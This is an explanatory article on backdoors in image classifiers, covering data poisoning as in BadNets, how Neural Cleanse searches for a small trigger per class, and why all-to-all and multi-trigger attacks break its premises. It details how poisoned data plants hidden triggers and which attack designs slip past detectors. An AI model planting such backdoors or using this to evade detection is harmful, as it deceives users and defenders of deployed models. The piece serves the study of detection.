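# Why minimal-perturbation backdoor detectors fail against all-to-all attacks

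## Backdoors in image classifiers and the task of detecting them

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Much of the research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when the trigger is present (such as a small sticker or a few bright pixels in a corner), it outputs a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The first published backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017, and detectors followed soon after. Many detectors search a trained model for a single category that it will assign to pictures after an unusually small change. This search tends to fail against an all-to-all attack, in which the same trigger causes a wrong label that depends on the picture's true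 category.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale scans, has 28 by 28 pixels and so 784 numbers. The possible answers are ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. A neural network turns the 784 numbers into ten scores, usually probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, of which there may be millions. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of labelled images to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions disagree with the labels.

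Geometrically, each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with a single predicted class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the top two scores tie. Changing some pixels moves the point, and the prediction changes if the point crosses a boundary. The length of the shortest move into another class's region measures how close the image was to that class. Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, and many related detectors work by estimating moves of this sort.

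### Planting a backdoor

The standard way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training set. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a share of the MNIST training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner is dark in genuine MNIST images, so the bright pixel distinguished the copies from the originals, and the network could fit both sets of labels.

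The source class is the true class of an image to which the attacker adds the trigger, and the target class is the wrong class that the attacker wants the network to output. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. A network trained without a backdoor misclassified 0.5% of ordinary test digits. The backdoored networks' error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and they classified at most 0.09% of triggered digits as anything other than the target class.

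Papers report those two results as clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered images that it puts in the attacker's intended class. When there is a single target class, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves images of that class out of the attack success rate. This makes sense because a working classifier would put them in that class anyway.

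The same method works on more realistic tasks. Gu and colleagues also trained a detector of American traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. The detector mislabelled 90.3% of triggered stop signs this way, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

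An attacker may need to poison very few training images. The attack in the digit experiments worked when 10% of the training set carried the trigger, but Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack, triggered by black-framed glasses, in which poisoning about one image in ten thousand gave an attack success rate above 90%. A contractor who trains the model can add poisoned images, and so can a stranger who leaves them on the web for a data collector to find. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code and direct edits to the weights as ways to insert a backdoor.

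### Patch triggers and additive triggers

Two formulas cover most of the triggers that matter for the detectors in question. A patch trigger replaces part of the image:

x′ = (1 − m) x + m u

Here x is the original image, u holds the pixel values of the patch, and m is a mask of the same height and width as the image, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For the single-pixel trigger on MNIST, m contains one 1 and 783 zeros. The natural measure of a patch's size is the sum of the entries of m (its L1 norm), which counts the pixels replaced. If the entries can also take values between 0 and 1, the formula blends the patch into the image. At 0.2, for instance, the black-framed glasses appear only faintly over the face.

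An additive trigger leaves the original in place and adds a fixed pattern v to it:

x′ = x + v

In practice, the attacker clips the resulting image so that every pixel stays within its valid range, such as 0 to 255. The pattern may change every pixel very slightly or a few pixels more strongly. Researchers usually measure its size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

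A white square of nine pixels is tiny by the first measure of size but may be large by the second, and a faint texture over the whole picture can be the reverse. A detector that minimises one measure may therefore miss a trigger that is small only by the other. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) addresses this by running two searches on each model, one for patches and one for additive patterns, and flags the model if either search finds a trigger. Some triggers fit neither formula well. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite with 20 attack algorithms, includes several attacks whose trigger changes from one image to the next.

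### What the defender has to work with

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, describe three potential users of such a detector: a phone app user who never saw the data used to train the app's classifier, a company that outsourced training because it was too expensive to do in-house, and someone who inherited an old system whose training data no longer exist. All three have to decide whether to trust a model that has already been trained, which researchers call the post-training setting.

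The defender usually has the model, including its weights, and a small number of clean images, but not the training set, an example of the trigger, or a reference model known to be clean. Xiang, Xiong and Li point out that a defender who had a clean model for the task could just use that one. The defender usually can't train a replacement either because, as *L-RED* (2020) observes, there are too few clean images to train even a shallow network. The searches in *UMD* used 10 images per class for additive triggers and 20 for patches. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for classifiers adapted from a model that links images with text, similarly assumes full access to the weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the classifier's own task, and no triggered samples.

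Some research assumes the defender has more to work with. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests from 2020, gave competitors collections of models labelled clean or backdoored to learn from, with about 1,000 models in each of the early image rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that the organisers shrank these collections to make the conditions more realistic, in some later rounds to one clean and one backdoored model. Results that depend on a large labelled collection are weak evidence of what the phone user could do.

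Measuring the model's error rate on clean images does not reveal a backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger and the attacker has trained the model to classify such images correctly. In one of the networks that Gu and colleagues backdoored with an all-to-all attack, the average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor, but the backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as the attacker intended. Even when a backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images, a defender without a clean reference model cannot tell that loss from ordinary imperfect training.

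Testing every possible trigger is also infeasible. A grey-scale patch of three by three pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, allows about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, not counting the choice of where to place it. Detectors therefore use the model's weights to compute which changes to the input would raise the score of a given class. They follow these changes to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to that class.

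### Fooling patterns that nobody planted

Such patterns also exist in models without backdoors, which makes detection difficult. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Each of these changes is computed for one image, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one for each of six well-known networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. The perturbations changed the predicted label of between 78% and 94% of images not used in the computation.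 With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it, whereas both kinds of adversarial pattern are computed from a model whose training nobody corrupted. A backdoor trigger also leads to a label chosen beforehand, while the universal perturbations only had to produce a different label.

These distinctions are hard for a defender to see. If a patch causes strong misclassification, Reese and colleagues write, it could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. A detector can instead rely on the size of the change needed to cause misclassification. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis start from the observation that, in a cleanly trained network, a single change that moves all images of one class into another given class must be much larger than a change that moves one image. In a backdoored network, the trigger is itself a small change that moves them all.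 This pattern usually holds, but a clean model in which some class happens to be easy to reach will look attacked.

### Scoring a detector

Evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate, which is the share of attacked models it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. The detection rate means little on its own, because a program that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%.

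This has happened in tests. To show why their method needed all its parts, Xiang, Xiong and Li tested a simplified version that compared the sizes of the triggers found for every combination of source and target class. It flagged all 40 attacked models and all 10 clean ones, although they had set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 5%. In their main comparison, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse flagged 55% of the models with a single target class and 40% of the clean models. On traffic signs, with 43 classes, it did better, at 85% and 10%. These percentages are rough, because with ten clean models one more mistake moves the false alarm rate by ten points. Half of the attacked models also carried an additive trigger, which Neural Cleanse's patch search was not designed to find.

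Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so moving the threshold to catch more attacked models also produces more false alarms. TrojAI uses the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn attacked model gets a higher score than a randomly drawn clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This is a fair way to rank detectors in a contest, but a defender with a single suspect model still has to choose a threshold.

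The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many of the models have backdoors. About half of the TrojAI models did, presumably far more than in practice. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will correctly flag 90 models out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six alarms will be false.

A detector's false alarm rate on one batch of clean models may also not hold for the next. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, describes a detector that raised no false alarms until the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the weights). Two of those models scored just above the threshold. Rescaling every model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both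 false alarms, but this requires clean models, which the defender in the post-training setting does not have.

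## How Neural Cleanse looks for a single target class

Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) to detect whether a trained classifier has a backdoor and, if so, which class it targets. The earlier defences they knew of could weaken a backdoor but assumed the model had one. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. It then flags any class whose patch is unusually small. Methods that work this way are minimal-perturbation detectors. Most later ones reuse the Neural Cleanse search, as Tao, Shen and colleagues point out in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022).

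### The shortcut to the target class

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C, and a single feature separates them, so that their images lie along a line with A at one end and C at the other. In a clean model, an image of C has to move most of the way along the line before the model labels it A. Now suppose an attacker trains the model to label any image with the trigger as A. The trigger adds a second direction, at right angles to the line. An image of B or C that moves a short way in this direction enters A's region, wherever on the line it started. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut.

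They express the idea as an inequality. Let δ(i→t) be the size of the smallest single change that moves all images of class i into class t, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. If the trigger works on class i, then

δ(i→t) ≤ |T|

because the trigger is itself a change that moves those images, and the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. If the trigger works on every class except t, the same bound applies to δ(all→t), the smallest change that moves the images of all other classes into t. Wang and colleagues then add a claim about the classes that the attacker did not target:

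δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(all→i), taken over every class i other than t

The sign ≪ means "is far smaller than". The bound by |T| follows from the definition of a trigger, but the ≪ is an empirical claim about trained networks. It fails if some clean class is easy to reach from everywhere, or if the trigger is large. It also fails if the attacker has built shortcuts to other classes, because the minimum on the right then includes a class that is as easy to reach as t.

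### Computing the smallest patch

Nobody can calculate δ(all→t) exactly for a real network, so Neural Cleanse approximates it. The starting point is the patch formula, x′ = (1 − m) x + m u. The defender doesn't know the attacker's mask m or pixel values u, and for each candidate target class t searches for the m and u that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ |m|

over a set of clean images x from the other classes. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the patched image. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t, so it is close to zero when the model confidently puts the patched image in t. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, and the number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

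The entries of m may take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can make gradual improvements, which an all-or-nothing mask would not allow. At each step, the search computes how a slight change in each entry of m and u would affect the total, then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step many times, as in training a network, except that the patch changes while the weights stay fixed.

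If λ is too small, the search returns a large patch that nearly always works, and if λ is too large, it returns a tiny patch that rarely works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of the images to class t. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact percentage. Holding the success rate at the same level makes patch sizes comparable between classes, but it also means that only the size, not the success rate, can be used to detect a backdoor. In the *CLIP-Inspector* experiments, Neural Cleanse found patches that worked on more than 99% of images for every kind of backdoor tested, and the success rate for clean classes differed by less than one percentage point.

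Each search produces a reverse-engineered trigger for one class, and the L1 norm of the trigger's mask is that class's trigger norm. A ten-class model requires ten searches. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full scan of a larger one could take 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search after about ten steps and finishing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest trigger norms at that point and another 100 picked at random for comparison.

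A trigger norm is only an upper estimate of the size of the smallest possible patch. Tao and colleagues showed that the search can get stuck because it adjusts m and u together while they are multiplied by each other. It may settle on a patch that no slight adjustment improves, even though a much smaller one exists. In a clean model trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, they looked for a patch that would make the model classify aeroplanes as dogs. The Neural Cleanse search changed 725 pixels, many of them only faintly, and the patch worked on 66% of test images. Their own search, which drops the mask and penalises each pixel's change directly, changed 39 pixels and reached 83%. Neural Cleanse only compares classes with one another, so overestimates do little harm when they affect all classes alike, but they matter when the search misses the small patch for the target class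 in particular.

### Picking out the unusual class

Finally, Neural Cleanse decides whether the smallest trigger norm is suspiciously small by comparing each class's norm with those of the other classes in the same model. A fixed pixel threshold would not suit every model because image sizes and tasks differ.

Take an invented model with ten classes and these trigger norms, in order of size:

12, 78, 84, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126

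The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 97.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 85.5, 19.5, 13.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6.5, 12.5, 20.5 and 28.5. The median of these distances is 13. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, a measure of the typical spread. The anomaly index of a class is

|norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed values, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. In the example the product is about 19.3, so the class with norm 12 has an anomaly index of 85.5 / 19.3, or about 4.4. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, because a class that is unusually hard to reach is not suspicious. Here the cut-off is a norm of about 59, and only the class with norm 12 is below it.

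Wang and colleagues chose the MAD because a few extreme values hardly affect it. The standard deviation of the ten norms is about 32, mostly because of the suspicious class's norm of 12, so that class would lie only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The MAD avoids this problem only when outliers are a minority, because the median and the MAD both describe the middle of the list.

The test depends only on how a patch's size compares with the sizes of the other patches, not on how strongly the patch works. If the target class's patch had a norm of 60 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same, the class's index would be 1.9, and the model would pass as clean, even though the backdoor would work just as well.

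The threshold of 2 is also fairly lenient. Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of over 95% that the class is an outlier, but 95% is the share of normally distributed values that fall within two standard deviations of the centre. About 2.3% fall more than two standard deviations below it, so roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one class below the cut-off by chance. This is only a rough guide because real trigger norms do not follow a normal distribution. They cannot be negative, and Wang and colleagues note that their distribution is lopsided.

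### The original tests

Wang and colleagues used data poisoning to plant backdoors in four classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs, and two for faces (PubFig and YouTube Face). Each model had one randomly chosen target class. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered 1% to 2% of the image, and its attack success rate was above 97%. They also tested two face recognisers, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, that other researchers had backdoored with the Trojan attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

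In all six backdoored models, the class with the smallest trigger norm had an anomaly index above 3, while the index stayed below 2 in the clean versions of the same models. These runs used the training images, which many defenders would not have, but the results held when Wang and colleagues repeated the search with half of the test images.

The sizes of the reverse-engineered triggers agree with the inequality, since each is smaller than the trigger that the attacker used:

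| Model | Classes | Norm of attacker's trigger | Norm of reverse-engineered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four models with poisoned training data, the reverse-engineered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked much like it. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere, looked different, and was six to eleven times smaller, but caused the same misclassification. Wang and colleagues also compared which neurons in a late layer responded most to each version of the trigger. The overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was 0.58 to 0.89 in the poisoned models but only 0.10 to 0.12 in the Trojan models. A reverse-engineered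 trigger is therefore a small change that activates the backdoor, but it is not always a copy of the attacker's pattern.

The detector flagged the true target class in every backdoored model, but in two of them it also flagged clean classes: 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The faster version of the scan wrongly flagged nine classes in YouTube Face and gave the target almost the same anomaly index (3.92 against 3.91). Wang and colleagues do not consider these errors a problem, arguing that the flagged classes really are easier to reach than the others, so the warning is useful. Their repair step briefly retrains the model on correctly labelled images carrying the reverse-engineered trigger, and applying it to the wrongly flagged classes lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. This argument works for a user who plans to repair the model anyway, but not for someone who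 has to accept or reject it, because a clean model with even one such class would fail the test.

The absence of false alarms on the clean models is also limited evidence, because the two Trojan models share the same clean original, leaving only five distinct clean models. Zero false alarms in five trials is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a false alarm rate of up to about 45%. Xiang, Xiong and Li later measured a rate of 40% on clean CIFAR-10 models, which is within that range.

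*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) supports the main finding for a single target. It compares the trigger norms of all classes in models with different numbers of targets. In the model with one target class, that class clearly had the lowest norm, and Neural Cleanse identified the trigger and removed the backdoor.

### Three premises

The inference from an unusually small patch to a backdoor depends on three premises about the attack:

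1. The trigger is small.
2. One trigger carries images of every other class to the target class.
3. Most classes are clean.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the target class has a small trigger norm. Premise 3 makes that norm stand out, because the median is then set by classes the attacker did not target.

Wang and colleagues tested premise 1 by enlarging the white square on the traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image, the target's trigger norm became indistinguishable from those of the other classes, and its anomaly index fell below 2. The limit depends on how large a patch it takes to move every input into one clean class. It was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since more classes require a larger patch.

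Premise 1 can hold even when the attacker's trigger covers the whole image, because only the smallest change that activates the backdoor has to be small. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the picture instead of adding a patch. Neural Cleanse missed all four published WaNet models that Tao and colleagues tested, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. When they replaced its search with their own, the same outlier test gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15 and caught all four. The models had picked up simple features of the warped images, such as curly lines, which a small pattern could imitate. A search that fails to find this small change can miss a backdoor that satisfies all three premises.

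Wang and colleagues include premise 2 in their definition of a backdoor, in which the trigger sends arbitrary inputs to the same target label. Guo and colleagues treat it as the assumption common to all methods that reconstruct triggers. The search relies on this premise because the same m and u have to work on images from all the other classes at once. If the trigger affects only some source classes, the patch must also change the classification of images on which the backdoor has no effect, and its norm may be as large as for a clean class. Wang and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately.

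Premise 2 still holds when several triggers share one target, as long as each trigger works on every class. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model with nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target. A single run found only one square, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

Wang and colleagues state premise 3 outright. They write that one or more classes can be infected, but "we assume the majority of labels remain uninfected". They reason that backdoors depend on stealth, so an attacker would not risk detection by planting many in one model. But extra backdoors can make a model harder to catch with an outlier test, since each additional target class makes the others less unusual. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the index fell when many classes were infected. Their reasoning also concerns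 separate backdoors, each with its own trigger, whereas an attacker can make every class a target with a single trigger. Gu and colleagues had already done this in 2017, in the paper from which Wang and colleagues took their poisoning method.

### Trigger search in the TrojAI contests

The broadest recent evidence on trigger search comes from the TrojAI contests. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" of the contests, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical irregularities in a model's weights, was much faster but much less effective on large models than on small ones.

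Reese and colleagues list 17 rounds, more than half of the total, in which trigger search performed acceptably. The best team's area under the ROC curve was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and 0.86 in the image round of September 2022. It was 0.96 and 0.93 in two object detection rounds, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. Results varied a good deal between teams. In the round where the best score was 0.93, another team using trigger search scored 0.61.

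These scores come from methods that go well beyond the 2019 original. K-Arm, a scanner from one of the teams, repeatedly picks one class to work on, favouring those whose patch is already small or shrinking quickly, instead of completing the search for every class. This cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and a similar scanner. For object detection, Neural Cleanse and other existing scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, although the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, which concentrates on the most promising pairs of classes and regions of the image, took a few hundred seconds.

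Some teams also relied on the labelled models that the contests supplied. TopoTrigger, which did well in the image rounds, computes several candidate triggers per model and passes their shape, colour and success rate to a second classifier trained on such models. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models. The organisers tried to train the contest models to be as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This training makes clean classes harder to reach, which widens the gap that trigger search relies on. In a round without it, many clean models contained small patches that worked like triggers and caused a substantial number of false alarms.

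Some of the high scores in the list come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. The method that scored perfectly in two rounds on game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input, without explicitly searching for a trigger. BAIT, which earned one of the two perfect scores on large language models, reconstructs the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, but not the trigger.

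Reese and colleagues note that trigger search assumes a trigger that is consistent across inputs and small in terms of the features the model uses, which may not hold for complex or adaptive triggers. They add that the search takes a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target class or when the trigger resembles something in ordinary data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the approach worked at first for single triggers in image classifiers but has significant difficulty with multi-part triggers. The survey also describes DeBackdoor, a newer search designed for defenders with very little data, which detected backdoors almost perfectly across several architectures, datasets and types of attack.

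Reese and colleagues list limits related to the trigger and the computation the search needs, but not the share of classes that the attacker targets. The contests did little to test the effect of that share. An image classifier in TrojAI contained at most four triggers, each leading to a single target class, so even the best scores are weak evidence about how detectors perform on models in which every class is a target.

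## The all-to-all attack

In the attacks that Neural Cleanse was built to find, every triggered image ends up in the same class. An all-to-all attack also uses a single trigger, but the wrong label depends on what the image shows. The attacker chooses the trigger and a map G, which assigns a wrong class to each true class. The backdoored model labels an ordinary image of class y as y and a triggered image of class y as G(y). The classic map is

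G(y) = (y + 1) mod K

where K is the number of classes, numbered from 0 to K − 1. Each class moves to the next, and "mod K", the remainder after division by K, sends the last class back to 0.

A hypothetical classifier has four classes: cat (0), dog (1), ship (2) and truck (3). Since G(3) = 4 mod 4 = 0, the model labels a truck image that contains the trigger as a cat. The table compares this attack with an all-to-one attack whose target is cat.

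| True class | No trigger | Trigger, all-to-one | Trigger, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 1, dog | dog | cat | ship |
| 2, ship | ship | cat | truck |
| 3, truck | truck | cat | cat |

In the last column, every class appears once as a target. A class pair is an ordered pair of a source class and a different target class, so four classes form 12 class pairs. The backdoor pairs are those in which the trigger sends inputs from the source class to the target class. The all-to-all attack has four, one per source class, and the all-to-one attack has three, all with cat as the target. With K classes, an all-to-all attack has K backdoor pairs out of K(K − 1), which is 10 of 90 for the digits and 43 of 1,806 for the German traffic signs.

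Every test image counts towards the success rate of an all-to-all attack, because G never maps a class to itself and so no image already belongs to its target class.

### The experiment in BadNets

The all-to-all attack goes back to the 2017 digit experiments of Gu and colleagues. They trained a network to label a triggered digit i as i + 1, so that a 3 became a 4. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in one corner of the image or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. On average, the network missed the intended label on 0.56% of triggered test digits, slightly more than its 0.48% error on ordinary digits. The error on triggered images ranged from 0.18% for the digit 1 to 0.99% for the digit 9, which the network also misclassified most often without the trigger.

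Gu and colleagues explain what such a network has to compute by imagining two copies of a digit classifier, one that outputs the correct digit and one that outputs the digit plus one. A third network checks for the trigger and selects which answer to use. The attacker can't build this because the user specifies the architecture, so the experiment tested whether one ordinary network could learn to do the same job. Gu and colleagues found filters (small grids of weights slid across the image) in the first layer of the trained networks that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger.

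Some of the digit attacks required adjusting training settings, such as the step size, before the training error would come down. Only an attacker who runs the training can make these adjustments, which rules out one who only supplies poisoned images.

In a similar-looking attack from the same paper, Gu and colleagues gave each triggered traffic sign in the training set a randomly chosen wrong label. The resulting network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The attack was not all-to-all, though, because the attacker used no map to assign each true class a particular wrong label.

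### Which maps are possible

In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues define a family of single-trigger attacks by their sets of backdoor pairs. The source and target of each pair must differ, and no two pairs in a set may share a source class. The smallest attack is one-to-one, with a single pair such as stop sign to speed-limit sign. An all-to-one attack has K − 1 pairs with the same target. Many mixed cases lie between these and the all-to-all attack. For example, five of ten classes might each have their own target, while the trigger does nothing to the other five.

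The second condition holds because a classifier gives each image only one label. Suppose an attacker wants the same trigger to make the network classify cats as both dogs and ships. The poisoned training set then contains triggered cats labelled "dog" and triggered cats labelled "ship", and nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups. The success rates for the two targets can therefore add up to at most 100%, however long the network trains. So one trigger can create at most K backdoor pairs, one per source class, and an all-to-all attack creates all K.

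The map does not have to be cyclic. For their all-to-all tests, Xiang and colleagues drew random maps in which every class is the target of exactly one other class. Four classes allow nine such maps, and ten classes allow 1,334,961, so a defender cannot simply check the likely ones. An attacker who only wants stop signs misread as speed-limit signs can use any map that includes this pair.

### Attacks with separate triggers

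Sending the same image to several wrong classes takes several triggers. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, give the example of a company whose office doors open by face recognition. To enter several managers' offices, an intruder needs the system to identify the same face as a different manager at each door. An all-to-all backdoor can't do this, because it maps the intruder's true class to only one wrong identity.

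A separate-trigger attack plants several triggers in one model, each of which makes the model assign images of any class to that trigger's target class. In the four-class example, a red square might always produce "cat", a blue one "dog", a green one "ship" and a yellow one "truck". Together, these four triggers connect all 12 pairs of source and target classes, whereas the single all-to-all trigger connects four. Xiang and colleagues describe this kind of attack as several all-to-one attacks deployed together. Wang and colleagues had already tested it against Neural Cleanse in 2019. Hou and colleagues give each target several triggers, any one of which is enough to produce that target.

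Papers don't mark this difference consistently. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* uses "multi-target" for both attacks. Hou and colleagues reserve the term for attacks with separate triggers and classify the attack from i to i + 1 as "single-target", because each image can go to only one wrong class. A claim that a detector works against multi-target attacks may therefore not cover the all-to-all case.

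Both attacks can defeat Neural Cleanse, which is based on the premises that most classes are clean and that one trigger moves images of every other class into the target. Using a separate trigger for every class violates only the first premise, because each trigger still moves images of all classes into its target. The all-to-all attack also violates the second, because it moves images of only one source class into each target.

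### What the network has to learn

In an all-to-one attack, the trigger alone determines the label, so a network that detects it can ignore the rest of the image. In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. If it assigned every triggered image to the same class, it would output the attacker's intended label for only one of the ten digits. Its ordinary classification errors also affect its output on triggered images. If it mistakes a triggered 9 for a 4, it will output 5 instead of 0.

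This suggests that the success rate of an all-to-all attack is roughly capped at the share of triggered images whose true class the network can recognise. An all-to-one attack has no such cap. Xiang and colleagues' measurements fit this well. The figures below are percentages, each averaged over ten models. The patch was a small square of random colours, and the additive trigger was a faint X across the whole image. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

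| Images and trigger | Success, all-to-one | Success, all-to-all | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.73 | 91.44 | 93.54 | 93.32 |
| CIFAR-10, additive | 97.87 | 87.27 | 93.54 | 93.35 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 99.99 | 94.44 | 98.46 | 98.14 |
| Traffic signs, additive | 98.45 | 93.55 | 98.46 | 98.26 |
| Imagenette, additive | 99.70 | 82.31 | 88.81 | 88.17 |

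The success rates of the all-to-one attacks roughly matched or exceeded the clean models' accuracy on ordinary images. The all-to-all attacks had success rates below that accuracy in every case, and did worst on Imagenette, where the classifiers were also least accurate.

The type of trigger matters for the same reason. A pattern spread over the whole picture makes the object harder to recognise, while a patch in a corner leaves most of it intact. In tests with five target classes, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks* found success rates of about 90% for patches and below 80% for patterns blended over the whole image. The number of targets also affects training. With one target, the loss on poisoned images dropped quickly early on, but with ten it was higher than the loss on clean images.

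### How much poisoning it takes

The all-to-all attack is harder to plant because the network has to learn more from the same number of poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images. In an all-to-one attack, all 100 train the network to associate the trigger with one class. An all-to-all attack on ten classes divides them among ten pairs of source and target classes, leaving only about ten examples for each pair.

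At this rate, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* reports a success rate of 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. More poisoning reduces the difference between one target and ten, from 44 percentage points to about 11 at a poisoning rate of 5%. With ten targets, the success rate was 75.9% at a rate of 0.5% and 86.7% at 5%, compared with 97.4% for one target at 5%. Most of the remaining loss at 5% came with the second target, since the attack with two targets succeeded on 89.2% of triggered images, only slightly more than with ten. This would be expected if the main difficulty is having to recognise the true class at all. The success rate also depends on which wrong class the attacker assigns to each true class.

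More elaborate attacks show a smaller gap. *Impart* (2024) reports that WaNet, which slightly warps the image, reaches 99.56% on CIFAR-10 with one target and 94% in its all-to-all version. LIRA and WB also reach only about 94% in the all-to-all setting, even though they assume an attacker with access to the model.

Some all-to-all attacks fail. On Imagenette, the patch version was mostly unsuccessful, and Xiang and colleagues left it out of their detector comparison. They had created 200 poisoned images per source class, or 2,000 in total, for a training set of 9,469 images, so a shortage of poisoned images probably doesn't explain the failure. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a poisoning rate of 0.5% was too low for the network to learn the backdoor with 20 or more target classes.

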